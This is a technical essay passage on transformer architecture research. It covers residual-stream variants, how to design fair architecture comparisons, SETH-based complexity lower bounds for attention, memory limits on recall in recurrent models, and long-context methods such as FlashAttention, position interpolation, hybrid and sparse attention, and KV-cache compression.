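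Zhao and colleagues suggest that Hyper-Connections may need a larger model, and cite a positive result at 671 billion parameters. But the original experiments used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the smaller was almost the same size as the model Zhao and colleagues tested. The missing mixing is a much better explanation than scale, though the original models also trained on about 20 times as many tokens.

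Hyper-Connections can become unstable at scale. Xie and colleagues, at DeepSeek, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with them and saw its loss jump after about 12,000 steps. The original version had trained smoothly at 7 billion parameters, so a test at that size would not have revealed the instability. A signal passing through many layers is multiplied by each layer's matrix A, and nothing limits the size of the product. In the worst case, it amplified signals about 3,000-fold. Their variant, mHC, restricts A to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. The product of such matrices has the same property, so the mixing can't make the signal explode. With four streams, mHC increased training time by 6.7%. DeepSeek has since used it in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

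The Kimi Team introduced Attention Residuals in March 2026. Each layer takes a weighted average of all earlier outputs instead of adding them up equally. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which layer l takes the dot product of its learned query with a normalised copy of each earlier output, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Block Attention Residuals, a version that uses fewer resources, adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and then takes a weighted average of the block sums.

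The Kimi Team reported that Attention Residuals improved a large mixture-of-experts model's results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter test, the method raised the loss by 0.33 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting the training compute by nine-tenths would raise the loss about as much. Zhao and colleagues checked their code line by line against the original paper and concluded that the method doesn't help small models without mixture-of-experts.

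But their version differs from the formula in other papers in at least two ways. It divides the scores by the square root of the model's width, which makes them 45 times smaller at this size, so the model learns more slowly to prefer one layer over another. It also starts the queries at random values, while *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) starts them at zero. The random start probably matters little, because the division makes the initial weights nearly equal. Nobody has shown that either difference caused the failure, but when a method that works elsewhere produces a loss this large, the cause is more likely to be a poor fit with the code or settings than a small model's inability to benefit.

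The method has some support from outside the team that invented it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model built with the block version. Its developers kept a learned scale in the normalisation step because it improved their results. This adoption shows that another team considered the change worthwhile, but not how much compute it saved. Neither Hyper-Connections nor Attention Residuals has good evidence for a gain as large as a doubling.

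### What a convincing test needs

The tester should first reproduce the original result, because a failure is hard to interpret otherwise. For Hyper-Connections, this would mean implementing the full method and repeating the comparison at 1 billion parameters. If the gain appears there but vanishes under a new training recipe, the new recipe is the cause. If the gain never appears, either the new code or the original claim is wrong.

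The baseline and the new design need the same amount of tuning. A fixed training recipe favours the baseline, because researchers chose the recipe to suit it. Zhao and colleagues kept the same learning rate at both sizes, and HybridNorm broke down shortly after the rate reached its peak, so a lower peak might have prevented the failure. Tuning only the new design would favour that design instead. A fair compromise is to try the same number of learning rates for each design and report the results at both the default rate and the best rate, since a change that works only after careful tuning takes more work to adopt.

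The number of seeds should depend on the size of the gain to be detected. With noise of 0.21 points and 19 changes to test, reliably detecting a gain of half a point takes about five runs of each design. Researchers can save compute by running every design once and repeating only the most promising, as long as they judge those on the new runs alone. At every model size, the baseline needs at least as many runs as any other design, because every comparison depends on it.

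A controlled test needs to cover more than one model size. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) sets up a comparison of the plain transformer, mHC and Attention Residuals at four sizes, with the same amount of training data for each design at a given size. It fits a curve to the plain transformer's losses and uses it to calculate how much compute the plain design would need to match each of the others, which gives a compute-equivalent gain. But the method averages this gain over the four sizes, which would hide how it changes with size, the trend that matters most. A gain that rises from 1.2× to 1.5× as models grow is far more promising than one that falls from 1.5× to 1.2×, even though the averages are the same. The calculation should also use measured training time, since an operation count would miss most of mHC's 6.7% overhead.

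Finally, the test has to cover the conditions in which the change is supposed to help. Zhao and colleagues used inputs of 1,024 tokens, but SSMax was designed for long inputs, so their experiment could reveal its drawbacks but could hardly show its benefits. At that length and model width, comparing tokens takes only about 4% of a layer's arithmetic. A replacement for attention meant to reduce compute therefore needs tests at the lengths where it would do so, on tasks that require finding and combining distant information.

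A company can afford such a test, but most academics can't. Five runs each of a new design and a baseline at 1.2 billion parameters take about 1.7×10²¹ operations, and trying five learning rates for each design doubles that. Adding one run of each design at 10²¹ operations brings the total to about 5×10²¹, or 0.5% of a 10²⁴-operation training run.

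## What complexity theory rules out for long contexts

A proof in complexity theory can cover every possible algorithm, while experiments can compare only designs that somebody has built. Such a proof might therefore settle whether dense attention has a much faster replacement. Since 2022, theorists have shown that computing attention takes roughly quadratic time in the worst case, if a widely used conjecture is true. Other results, which don't depend on any conjecture, show limits on how much a model with a fixed amount of memory can recall.

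### From logical formulas to attention

The conjecture concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of v true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most k variables and holds if at least one of them has the value specified for it. Checking all the assignments takes about 2^v steps. Faster methods exist for each k, but their advantage shrinks as k grows. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that the advantage shrinks to nothing, so that no single ε above zero allows k-SAT to be solved in 2^((1−ε)v) steps for every k. Nobody has proved SETH, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

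A reduction connects this conjecture to attention by turning a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. The first step converts k-SAT into a search for orthogonal vectors. It splits the v variables into two halves and lists all 2^(v/2) ways of setting each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition, which is 0 if the setting meets the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each list, have a dot product of zero exactly when every condition is met by at least one of the two settings, so an orthogonal pair gives a solution to the formula.

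With 40 variables, each list has about a million vectors, and there are as many pairs as there are assignments. An algorithm that could search two lists of n vectors in n^1.9 steps instead of n² would solve k-SAT with v variables in about 2^(0.95v) steps for every k, and SETH would be false.

The second step connects the vector problem to attention. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) converts the search for an orthogonal pair into a search for a pair whose dot product is at least t. One list of vectors serves as the queries and the other, multiplied by a constant C, as the keys. In the simplest version, without softmax's normalisation, attention returns for each query the sum of e^(C × dot product) over all n keys. If no pair reaches t, every sum is at most n × e^(C(t−1)), whereas a query with a match has a sum of at least e^(Ct).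 The paper sets C to 2 ln n, so with a million keys, one match adds a million times as much to the sum as a million near misses combined. A fast algorithm for attention could therefore be used to check quickly whether a match exists.

Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds, no algorithm can compute ordinary softmax attention over n tokens in n^(2−ε) time for any fixed ε above zero. Their proof requires the head dimension (the length of each query and key) to grow faster than log n. The result holds even if each output may be off by a fixed percentage below 100%.

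Replacing the exponential in attention with a polynomial makes the time linear in the input length n as well. If the weights are plain dot products, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and KᵀV is a small table whose size doesn't depend on n. For a polynomial of degree p, the time is proportional to both n and d^p, where d is the head dimension. With d = 128, a common choice, d^p is about 16,000 for degree 2 and 268 million for degree 4.

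### When small scores make attention easy

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that, when the head dimension is proportional to log n, the difficulty of approximating attention depends on B, the largest entry in the queries and keys. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), the paper's algorithm runs in almost linear time with an error smaller than any chosen power of 1/n. If B is a large enough multiple of √(log n) and SETH holds, then for some power of 1/n, no algorithm can keep the error that small in truly subquadratic time, meaning n^(2−q) for any fixed q above zero.

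In their version of attention, each score lies between −B² and B², so one token's weight can be at most e^(2B²) times another's. When B² grows more slowly than log n, this ratio grows more slowly than any power of n, and each token's share of the attention shrinks toward zero. The fast algorithm therefore works only where attention can't concentrate on a single token. If all but one of a million tokens have equal scores, the remaining token needs a score about 13.8 higher to receive half the weight. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the bounded-entry assumption rarely holds in practice, and they propose a fast method that doesn't need it.

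### A task that separates attention from faster models

A lower bound on attention does not apply to a model that uses something else in its place, so Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved a bound for a task instead. Each of n documents is represented by a list of zeros and ones that records which of ℓ key words it contains. The task is to find the least or most similar pair of documents, measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists.

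If SETH holds, no algorithm can find the least similar pair of documents in truly subquadratic time when ℓ is a large enough multiple of log n. The same is true of finding the most similar pair with one document from each of two collections. When both documents come from a single collection, the proof for the most similar pair requires longer lists, of length n^(c/log log n) for some constant c. Approximate versions are also hard. Deciding whether any pair is above or below a given similarity threshold is hard for some thresholds too, yet one attention unit with small feed-forward networks before and after it can do this. So if SETH holds, a very small transformer can do something that no subquadratic model can do on long enough inputs.

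For a large model, "long enough" may be very long. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2×10¹⁷ operations on a million tokens, not counting attention. Comparing every pair of a million vectors once, with 128 numbers in each, takes about 1.3×10¹⁴ operations. A subquadratic model of this size therefore does more than a thousand times as much arithmetic as the comparison needs, and the two amounts become equal only at about 1.6 billion tokens. The model might still fail because its layers never compare the right documents, but the theorem doesn't show that it must fail at a million tokens.

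### Short vectors and many heads

The previous results require the head dimension to grow with the input. For a fixed head dimension d, Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) time. It works at any temperature, the setting that controls how sharply softmax concentrates on the highest scores. For each query, the algorithm skips keys whose scores are far below the maximum, since their weights are negligible. For the remaining keys, it approximates the exponential with a polynomial and uses a geometric data structure to compute the sums.

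Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, reduced the time to about n^(2−2/(k+1)), where k is half of d, rounded down. The table below converts both exponents into savings over n² at a million tokens, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Head dimension | Saving, Gupta and colleagues | Saving, Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100× | 1,000,000× |
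| 4 | 32× | 10,000× |
| 8 | 5.6× | 250× |
| 16 | 2.4× | 22× |
| 64 | 1.2× | 2.3× |
| 128 | 1.1× | 1.5× |

At the head dimensions that language models use, the omitted factors would probably cancel the whole saving. The table suggests an unusual design, with many heads that each compare only a few numbers, but nobody has shown that such a model would predict text well. For a head dimension of 4 or more, a better exponent would also improve on the best known method for finding maximum dot products, which dates from the 1990s. If the head dimension grows with n, however slowly, a truly subquadratic algorithm would contradict SETH, as Huang and Chen note.

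These bounds concern one attention head, but a model with 64 layers of 64 heads has 4,096. For some problems, computing many instances together takes less computation than computing each separately. For example, multiplying an n × n matrix by n vectors one at a time takes about n³ operations, but multiplying it by all of them at once takes about n^2.372. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* that attention offers no such saving in the worst case. For L layers with H heads each, any algorithm needs about L × H × n² time if SETH holds and the model's width is at least a multiple of log n. The previous lower bound was only about n² + L × H × n.

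The proof uses the problem of finding three vectors that have no position where all three contain a 1. It builds a different third vector into each head's weights, and each head searches the input for the other two. The heads are designed to run unrelated searches, so this is a worst case over weights as well as inputs. In a trained model, some heads may be redundant, and a designer can also use fewer heads. A hybrid model with dense attention in one layer out of 64 still takes quadratic time, but it does 1/64 as many comparisons as a model with dense attention in every layer.

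### Rough answers and prepared caches

At realistic entry sizes, earlier bounds ruled out only extremely accurate algorithms. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that these bounds still allowed a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which is exact for practical purposes. They prove that if SETH holds, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 on every input, under the same conditions as Alman and Song's lower bound and with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that always answers 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2 without reading the input.

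The proof gives genuine keys a value of 1 and adds dummy keys with a value of 0. It scales the scores so that one genuine key close enough to the query outweighs all the dummies, while all the distant keys together have little effect. The output is near 1 if a close key exists and near 0 if not, so even a crude approximation of it shows whether there is a close key.

Haverbeck and colleagues extend the result to models that are writing an answer and already have a KV cache. Even with any polynomial amount of time to organise the cache in advance, an algorithm can't guarantee a useful approximation for each new query in n^(1−q) time. The limit also applies to sparse attention. If one token is guaranteed to receive at least 90% of a query's attention, an algorithm still can't, in the worst case, find a small set of tokens with that share in n^(1−q) time, so the search can take about as long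 as checking every token.

### How much a fixed memory can recall

A recurrent model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the input is, but recall is difficult. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra (2024), in *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*, test recall with a task in which the model reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6 and must later give the number that followed each letter.

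Perfect recall of n key-value pairs takes at least nb bits of memory if each value has b bits and the keys are known in advance. There are 2^(nb) possible lists of values, but a memory of s bits has only 2^s states. If s is less than nb, at least two lists leave the model in the same state. It then gives the same answers for both lists, so at least one answer is wrong. For 100,000 pairs with 16-bit values, enough to specify one of 65,536 tokens, the minimum is 1.6 million bits, or 200 kB. If the keys are arbitrary too, the model has to store them as well.

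Allowing occasional errors doesn't much reduce the memory a recurrent model needs. Arora and colleagues use a standard result about two people. One has a string of n bits and sends a single message to the other, who must then name the bit at some position. The message has to grow in proportion to n, even if the two people can use randomness and sometimes fail. A recurrent model's state is such a message, since it carries information from the part of the run that reads the pairs to the part that answers.

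Experiments from that period showed large gaps in recall. Arora and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and tested them on finding information in documents. Mamba, a recurrent model, scored 42% below the transformer on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 55% below it at 2,000. Their own model, Based, uses linear attention, which replaces the exponential in the attention weights so that the model can keep a running table instead of a KV cache. It scored 27% and 41% below the transformer at the same lengths.

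The counting bound doesn't explain these failures. At 16 bits per token, a 2,000-token document contains at most 32,000 bits. By their formula, one linear-attention layer with a width of 2,048 and only 16 features per key stores 32,768 numbers, more than one for every bit of the document. A more likely cause is how the model reads its state. A linear-attention table with D features per key can return arbitrary values exactly for at most D keys, because the stored values interfere with each other beyond that number. Better ways to write and read the state could therefore improve recall without more memory.

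In large models, the theoretical minimum is even further from what transformers use. The 64-layer model with a width of 8,192 from the earlier KV cache example stores about 1 MiB per token, or roughly a terabyte for a million tokens, while the tokens would fit in 2 MB. A linear-attention model of the same shape, with 128 features per key, would have a fixed state of 64 MiB at one byte per number, still about 30 times the size of the text. However, much of the cache's memory is used to avoid repeated computation, since a model that stored only the text would have to process it again to use it.

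Writing out intermediate steps doesn't solve the recall problem, because a model can't write down a fact that its state has already lost. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu prove that recurrent models with a small fixed memory can't perform several retrieval tasks on long inputs, even with chain-of-thought reasoning, although small transformers can. One of the tasks is deciding whether a list of connections forms a tree, which doesn't obviously require retrieval.

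Wen and colleagues found two remedies. The model can call a function that searches the original text, or it can have a single transformer layer added at the end. With chain of thought and either remedy, a recurrent model can in principle solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model, but Wen and colleagues also tested Mamba with one added transformer layer in experiments on the tree task, and they report that better retrieval can close the gap.

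Rereading can also reduce the memory needed, because a model that sees the question before the document only has to store the relevant value, which takes b bits instead of nb. Arora and colleagues have designed recurrent models that read the input more than once for this reason. A second reading doubles the computation, but the total remains linear in the length of the input.

### Worst cases and ordinary text

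The hard inputs in these proofs come from logical formulas, encoded so that any query might match any key and nothing else in the input indicates which. Ordinary text is much more predictable. Many useful links are to nearby words, repeated names or the start of a section, and a model can learn to find them. Duman Keles and colleagues left open how hard average inputs are, and Haverbeck and colleagues say that their bounds don't exclude methods that work well in practice or that rely on structure in the input. By their result, the relevant links must be easy to find as well as few.

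Ordinary use may also need fewer searches. Comparing every token in a million-token input with all the earlier ones takes 5×10¹¹ comparisons per head. If only the 1,000 tokens of the answer need to search the whole input, that falls to 10⁹, a 500-fold reduction. Many questions about long documents might need only these searches, although some, such as finding contradictions anywhere in a contract, could require comparisons throughout the input.

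Every theorem here also allows large savings. An algorithm that takes n²/1,000 steps is still quadratic, so none of them rules it out. They also allow one that takes n²/2^(√log₂ n) steps, which would be about 22 times faster than n² at a million tokens. The vector length each theorem requires can depend on the size of the saving, so ruling out a smaller saving may require longer vectors. None of the theorems gives a minimum number of operations for a head dimension of 128 and a million tokens.

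If SETH holds, the proofs rule out a general replacement for dense attention that gives nearly the same output on every input in truly subquadratic time. Such a replacement would have been the easiest kind of breakthrough to confirm and adopt. Like FlashAttention, it could have gone into existing models without retraining, and a proof of its accuracy would have replaced most of the testing.

The proofs are much weaker evidence against a cheap breakthrough in language modelling, because a new design doesn't have to reproduce attention's output. It only has to predict text and answer questions as well with less compute. Below about 100,000 tokens, attention accounts for less than half of the arithmetic in the large layer considered earlier, so most of the possible savings are in parts of the model that the proofs don't cover. At longer lengths, a successful design would have to exploit regularities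 in real text, as sparse attention in deployed models is already meant to do.

But without a guarantee for all inputs, developers have to test such a design on many kinds of long inputs, including ones where the relevant passage is hard to predict, because good average results could hide failures on unusual documents. The company Subquadratic's claim about its sparse attention, for example, doesn't contradict any of these theorems, so only such tests can show whether it is true.

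## What work on long contexts has gained, and at what cost

Since about 2019, researchers have looked for the kinds of savings the theorems still allow, so long context is a good test of whether a heavily studied problem still yields easy gains.

"Long context" can mean that a model accepts a long input without its predictions breaking down, that it processes the input at a reasonable cost, or that it makes good use of what the input contains. Progress on one doesn't imply progress on the others. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted 10 million tokens but didn't release it because it cost too much to run. Epoch AI also notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lose track and waste large sums of money well before their context windows are full.

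### The efficient-attention papers of 2019–2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published dozens of alternatives that use less compute than dense attention. Longformer and BigBird limited most tokens to a window of neighbours and let a few "global" tokens attend to the whole sequence. Reformer sorted similar queries and keys into groups and compared tokens only within a group. Linformer compressed the keys and values into a fixed number of summaries, and Performer approximated the exponential in a way that allows linear attention.

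Developers of large language models adopted few of these designs, partly because the designs could save so little computation. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a width of 12,288 and processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time. By the earlier formula, if every layer had used dense attention, comparing tokens would have taken about 1.4% of the model's arithmetic. Even a replacement that needed no arithmetic could have saved no more than that, so almost any loss of quality would have outweighed the saving. Performer also improved much more slowly with size than the plain transformer when Tay and colleagues tested it.

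FlashAttention then made dense attention itself cheaper in 2022 by never storing the full table of scores, which at 8,192 tokens takes 128 MiB for a single attention head, at two bytes per number. It loads one block of keys and values at a time into the chip's small, fast memory. For each query it keeps only the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, the update is

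m′ = the larger of m and the highest s_j

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′)·ℓ + Σ e^(s_j−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′)·o + Σ e^(s_j−m′)·v_j

After the last block, o/ℓ is exactly the average that standard attention would give. The amount of arithmetic still grows quadratically with length, but the extra memory grows only linearly.

FlashAttention was cheap to confirm, because anyone with one chip could check that its output matched standard attention to within rounding error.

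### Stretching the window by interpolating positions

Getting a model to accept longer inputs took even fewer resources. Most open models mark positions with rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With a head dimension of 128, there are 64 pairs, and pair i turns 10,000^(−i/64) radians per token, for i from 0 to 63. The fastest pair turns one radian (57°) per token, and the slowest turns about 1/8,660 of a radian.

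The first Llama models, from early 2023, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Over that distance, 41 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn, so training covers every angle they can produce. The other 23 complete only part of a turn. The slowest covers only 14° in training but reaches 54° at position 8,192. The model wasn't trained on such angles, so its attention scores can be badly wrong.

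Position interpolation divides every position by the factor of extension. If the window is extended fourfold, token 8,192 gets position 2,048, and every angle falls within the range covered in training. But neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, so the fastest pair turns by 14° between them instead of 57°. The model needs a little more training to adapt to the finer spacing.

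A hobbyist known as kaiokendev posted the idea in June 2023, and researchers at Meta published it independently the same month. The Meta researchers extended Llama's window from 2,048 to as many as 32,768 tokens with no more than 1,000 training steps. If each step used 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, that would be about half a billion tokens, or 0.05% of the trillion used to train the smallest Llama.

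Another hobbyist, bloc97, soon suggested on Reddit that changing the base of 10,000 was better than changing the positions. For a fourfold extension, the base rises by a factor of 4^(128/126), or about 4.09. The slowest pair then turns at exactly a quarter of its original speed, while the fastest pair's speed doesn't change, so the model can still tell neighbouring tokens apart. This worked to some extent without further training. YaRN, a method that bloc97 helped to develop later that year, doesn't change the fast pairs, fully interpolates those that never complete a turn, and blends the two treatments for the pairs in between.

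These methods multiplied the length of text a model could accept, using well under 1% of the original training compute. They saved no computation, and they didn't guarantee that a model would use the extra text. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes an experiment, published in February 2025, in which Adobe researchers hid a sentence such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" in a long text and asked models which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short prompts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 88% to 30%. Both models are now old, but each accepted well over 100,000 tokens at the time.

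### Hybrid models

Several ideas from the 2019–2021 papers have returned in large models, usually alongside dense attention. *HySparse* (2026) lists the main types of these hybrids. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash alternate dense attention with sliding windows, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens, sometimes as few as 128. Nvidia's Nemotron models and Jamba combine dense attention with Mamba layers, while Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear combine it with Gated DeltaNet or a variant.

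Gated DeltaNet changes how linear attention writes to its table S, which returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. To reduce interference between stored values, it doesn't just add each new entry to the table. It first fades the table slightly, giving S′, and then looks up the new key to see what the table already returns:

S_new = S′ + β(v − S′k)kᵀ

For a key vector of length one, β = 1 replaces the old value with the new one, and a smaller β moves the old value part of the way toward the new one. The model learns how much to fade what is stored and how much to correct it.

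Kimi Linear uses such layers for three-quarters of its depth and dense attention for the rest. According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), its developers found that this 3:1 ratio best balanced quality and efficiency, and reported better results than with full attention. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, Kimi Linear produces each output token in 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 for a model that uses only dense attention with a compressed cache. This is a 6.2-fold speedup, but keeping a quarter of the dense layers can cut attention's arithmetic by at most fourfold. The LessWrong post *debunking claims about subquadratic attention* attributes the rest of the speedup to the smaller KV cache, which lets one chip serve more users at once. The Kimi developers also tried replacing dense attention in every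 layer, but quality fell too much.

When none of the 128 tokens in a sliding window is relevant, an attention head still has to attend to some of them, because softmax weights add up to one. An attention sink fixes this by adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a hybrid without sinks did noticeably worse than dense attention on general benchmarks. With sinks it did about as well or better, and the version with a 128-token window beat the dense baseline on difficult reasoning tests.

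### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax mixed linear and dense attention in MiniMax-Text-01, but its M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, uses dense attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained that small hybrids of the two had matched dense attention on common benchmarks, and that "clear deficits" in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. Its researchers then designed tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they couldn't tell whether those tests would predict performance in still larger models. They also complained that software for linear attention was immature. Many linear attention layers take longer to move data than to compute, and they are sensitive to low-precision storage.

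For M2, MiniMax tried converting a dense model into a sliding-window hybrid, with further training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
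| Answering several retrieval queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating into a language learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Customer-service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer-service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid showed no clear loss on MMLU, MATH or inputs of 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the differences are large and all against it. The last two rows show how noisy the agent tests can be, since the hybrid won one and lost the other by a wide margin.

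The conflict with Xiaomi's results may come from how each company made its hybrid. MiniMax found that the heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining and hardly change afterward. Removing long-range attention from a trained model may therefore do more harm than training the model without it from the start. MiniMax also tried adding sinks and said that their absence wasn't the cause. Its worry about multi-step reasoning has some theoretical support. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a block with a single full-attention layer, however many recurrent layers it has, needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input length to chain lookups together in the worst case.

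Many readers took MiniMax's decision to use full attention in M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher who works on hybrids, objected that the company had never said so. Sun, M2's pretraining lead, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company was still working on efficient attention. Eight months later, MiniMax published a sparse design with Sun as a co-author.

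### Sparse attention that still scans everything

DeepSeek had meanwhile introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in its V3.2 model. A small indexer first gives every earlier token a score, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At position 131,072, that is one token in 64. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the indexer's formula. The score of entry s for token t is

I(t, s) = Σ_h w(t, h) · max(0, q(t, h) · k(s))

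where h runs over the indexer's heads, q and k are short queries and keys, and w weights each head. There is no exponential and no value to average, so a comparison is cheap. But the indexer still makes one for every pair of tokens.

MiniMax's own design works similarly, and the computation it needs is easier to calculate. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the input into blocks of 128 tokens, and an indexer scores each block by its highest-scoring token. Each group of query heads then attends to 16 blocks, always including the one around the current token. Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no selection, so they train the indexer to match the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens.

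For an input of N tokens, dense attention takes 2·H·d·N² operations in each layer, where H is the number of query heads and d their dimension. The sparse version takes

G·d_I·N² + 4·H·d·N·2,048

where G is the number of groups and d_I the indexer's dimension. The model has 64 query heads of dimension 128 in four groups, and d_I = 128 reproduces the published saving of 28.4× at a million tokens. The N² term is then exactly 1/32 of the dense cost, so the saving approaches 32× but can never exceed it. The table adds the rest of the model's arithmetic, at two operations for each of its 6 billion active parameters.

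| Input length (tokens) | Saving in attention | Saving in the whole model | Scan's share of sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 6.4× | 2.2× | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16× | 5.7× | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4× | 19× | 89% |
| 10,485,760 | 31.6× | 30× | 99% |

Attention accounts for half the arithmetic at about 18,000 tokens here, compared with about 98,000 in the dense layer considered at the start, so these savings begin at much shorter lengths. Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic in the feed-forward network but not the number of comparisons in attention, so the potential gain from sparse attention grew as mixture-of-experts became more successful. This helps explain why ideas that failed in 2020 work now.

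On real chips, the speed-up is smaller than the reduction in arithmetic implies, because choosing blocks takes time and reading scattered blocks uses memory less efficiently. At a million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured a 14.2-fold speed-up in prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, and a 7.6-fold speed-up in producing output.

Sparse attention has roughly matched dense attention in quality so far. Lai and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and the two losses were almost indistinguishable throughout. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for the dense one, and 77.5 against 75.0 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tests. They also converted a dense model to sparse attention with 400 billion tokens of further training, then gave it another 140 billion of long-input training.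 At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for dense attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET, which uses more realistic tasks. This conversion succeeded where the sliding-window one had failed, probably because sparse attention can still reach any token. The published quality comparisons stop at 128,000 tokens, where the saving in attention is 16×.

### Shrinking the cache

DSA keeps the whole KV cache because each new token may need a different 2,048 entries. DeepSeek's V4 models shrink the cache by merging tokens. In some layers, V4 combines every few tokens into one cache entry and applies DSA to the merged entries. In others, it merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the layout of the smaller V4-Flash. It has 21 layers of the first kind, which select 512 entries each, and 20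 of the second, which merge every 128 tokens into one entry. At a million tokens, each query in those 20 layers still reads 8,192 entries, and that number grows with the input. DeepSeek reports that, at that length, V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that goes further by sharing cache entries across layers and storing them at about four bits per number. In many cases, layers also share the selection of which entries to read. The shared cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens, while the dense 64-layer model in the earlier example would need about a terabyte. DeepSeek puts the reduction since its first model at 437-fold.

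V4.1-Flash also saves time when processing input. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most of the input skips the upper half. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter. Here, each 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so the raw number of operations probably grows faster.

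It's hard to say how much these changes reduce quality. DeepSeek reports that the model roughly matches V4-Pro before post-training, with a third of the parameters, but it used different training data and attributes some of the result to that data. Each change might reduce quality slightly, with better data hiding the loss. DeepSeek calls the loss from several of the changes "negligible" or "marginal", based on its own tests.

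### Has anyone changed how the cost grows?

The LessWrong post argues that all these designs are incremental, because the ones that work well in practice remain quadratic and reduce only the constant, while truly linear ones such as Mamba and RWKV do worse in frontier-sized models. For DSA, the author estimates that the scan takes about an eighth as much compute as dense attention, because the indexer's queries are half as large in total, it has no values to add up, and it works at half the precision. In DeepSeek's published figures, the cost per input token rises with position about eight times more slowly than before, which matches the estimate. The cost per output token rises about 20 times more slowly.

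The post is right about how computation grows with context length, and the later designs mostly confirm it. MiniMax's design reduces computation by at most 32×. In V4.1-Flash, the first indexer in the upper half scans the whole context and passes a shortlist of, for example, 16,384 entries to later indexers. Their work stays constant, but the first indexer's work still grows with the context. If the arithmetic per output token rises linearly with context length, the length-dependent part will equal the rest at about 4 million tokens.

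These gains are larger than "incremental" suggests. A 19-fold saving at a million tokens is more than four doublings, far above what Byrnes allows for any architecture change since 2018, although it applies only to long inputs. At today's input lengths, making compute grow more slowly with length would save less than reducing the constant factor already has. If MiniMax's scan required no arithmetic, the whole model would need 2.5 times less arithmetic at a million tokens and only 1.2 times less at 131,072.

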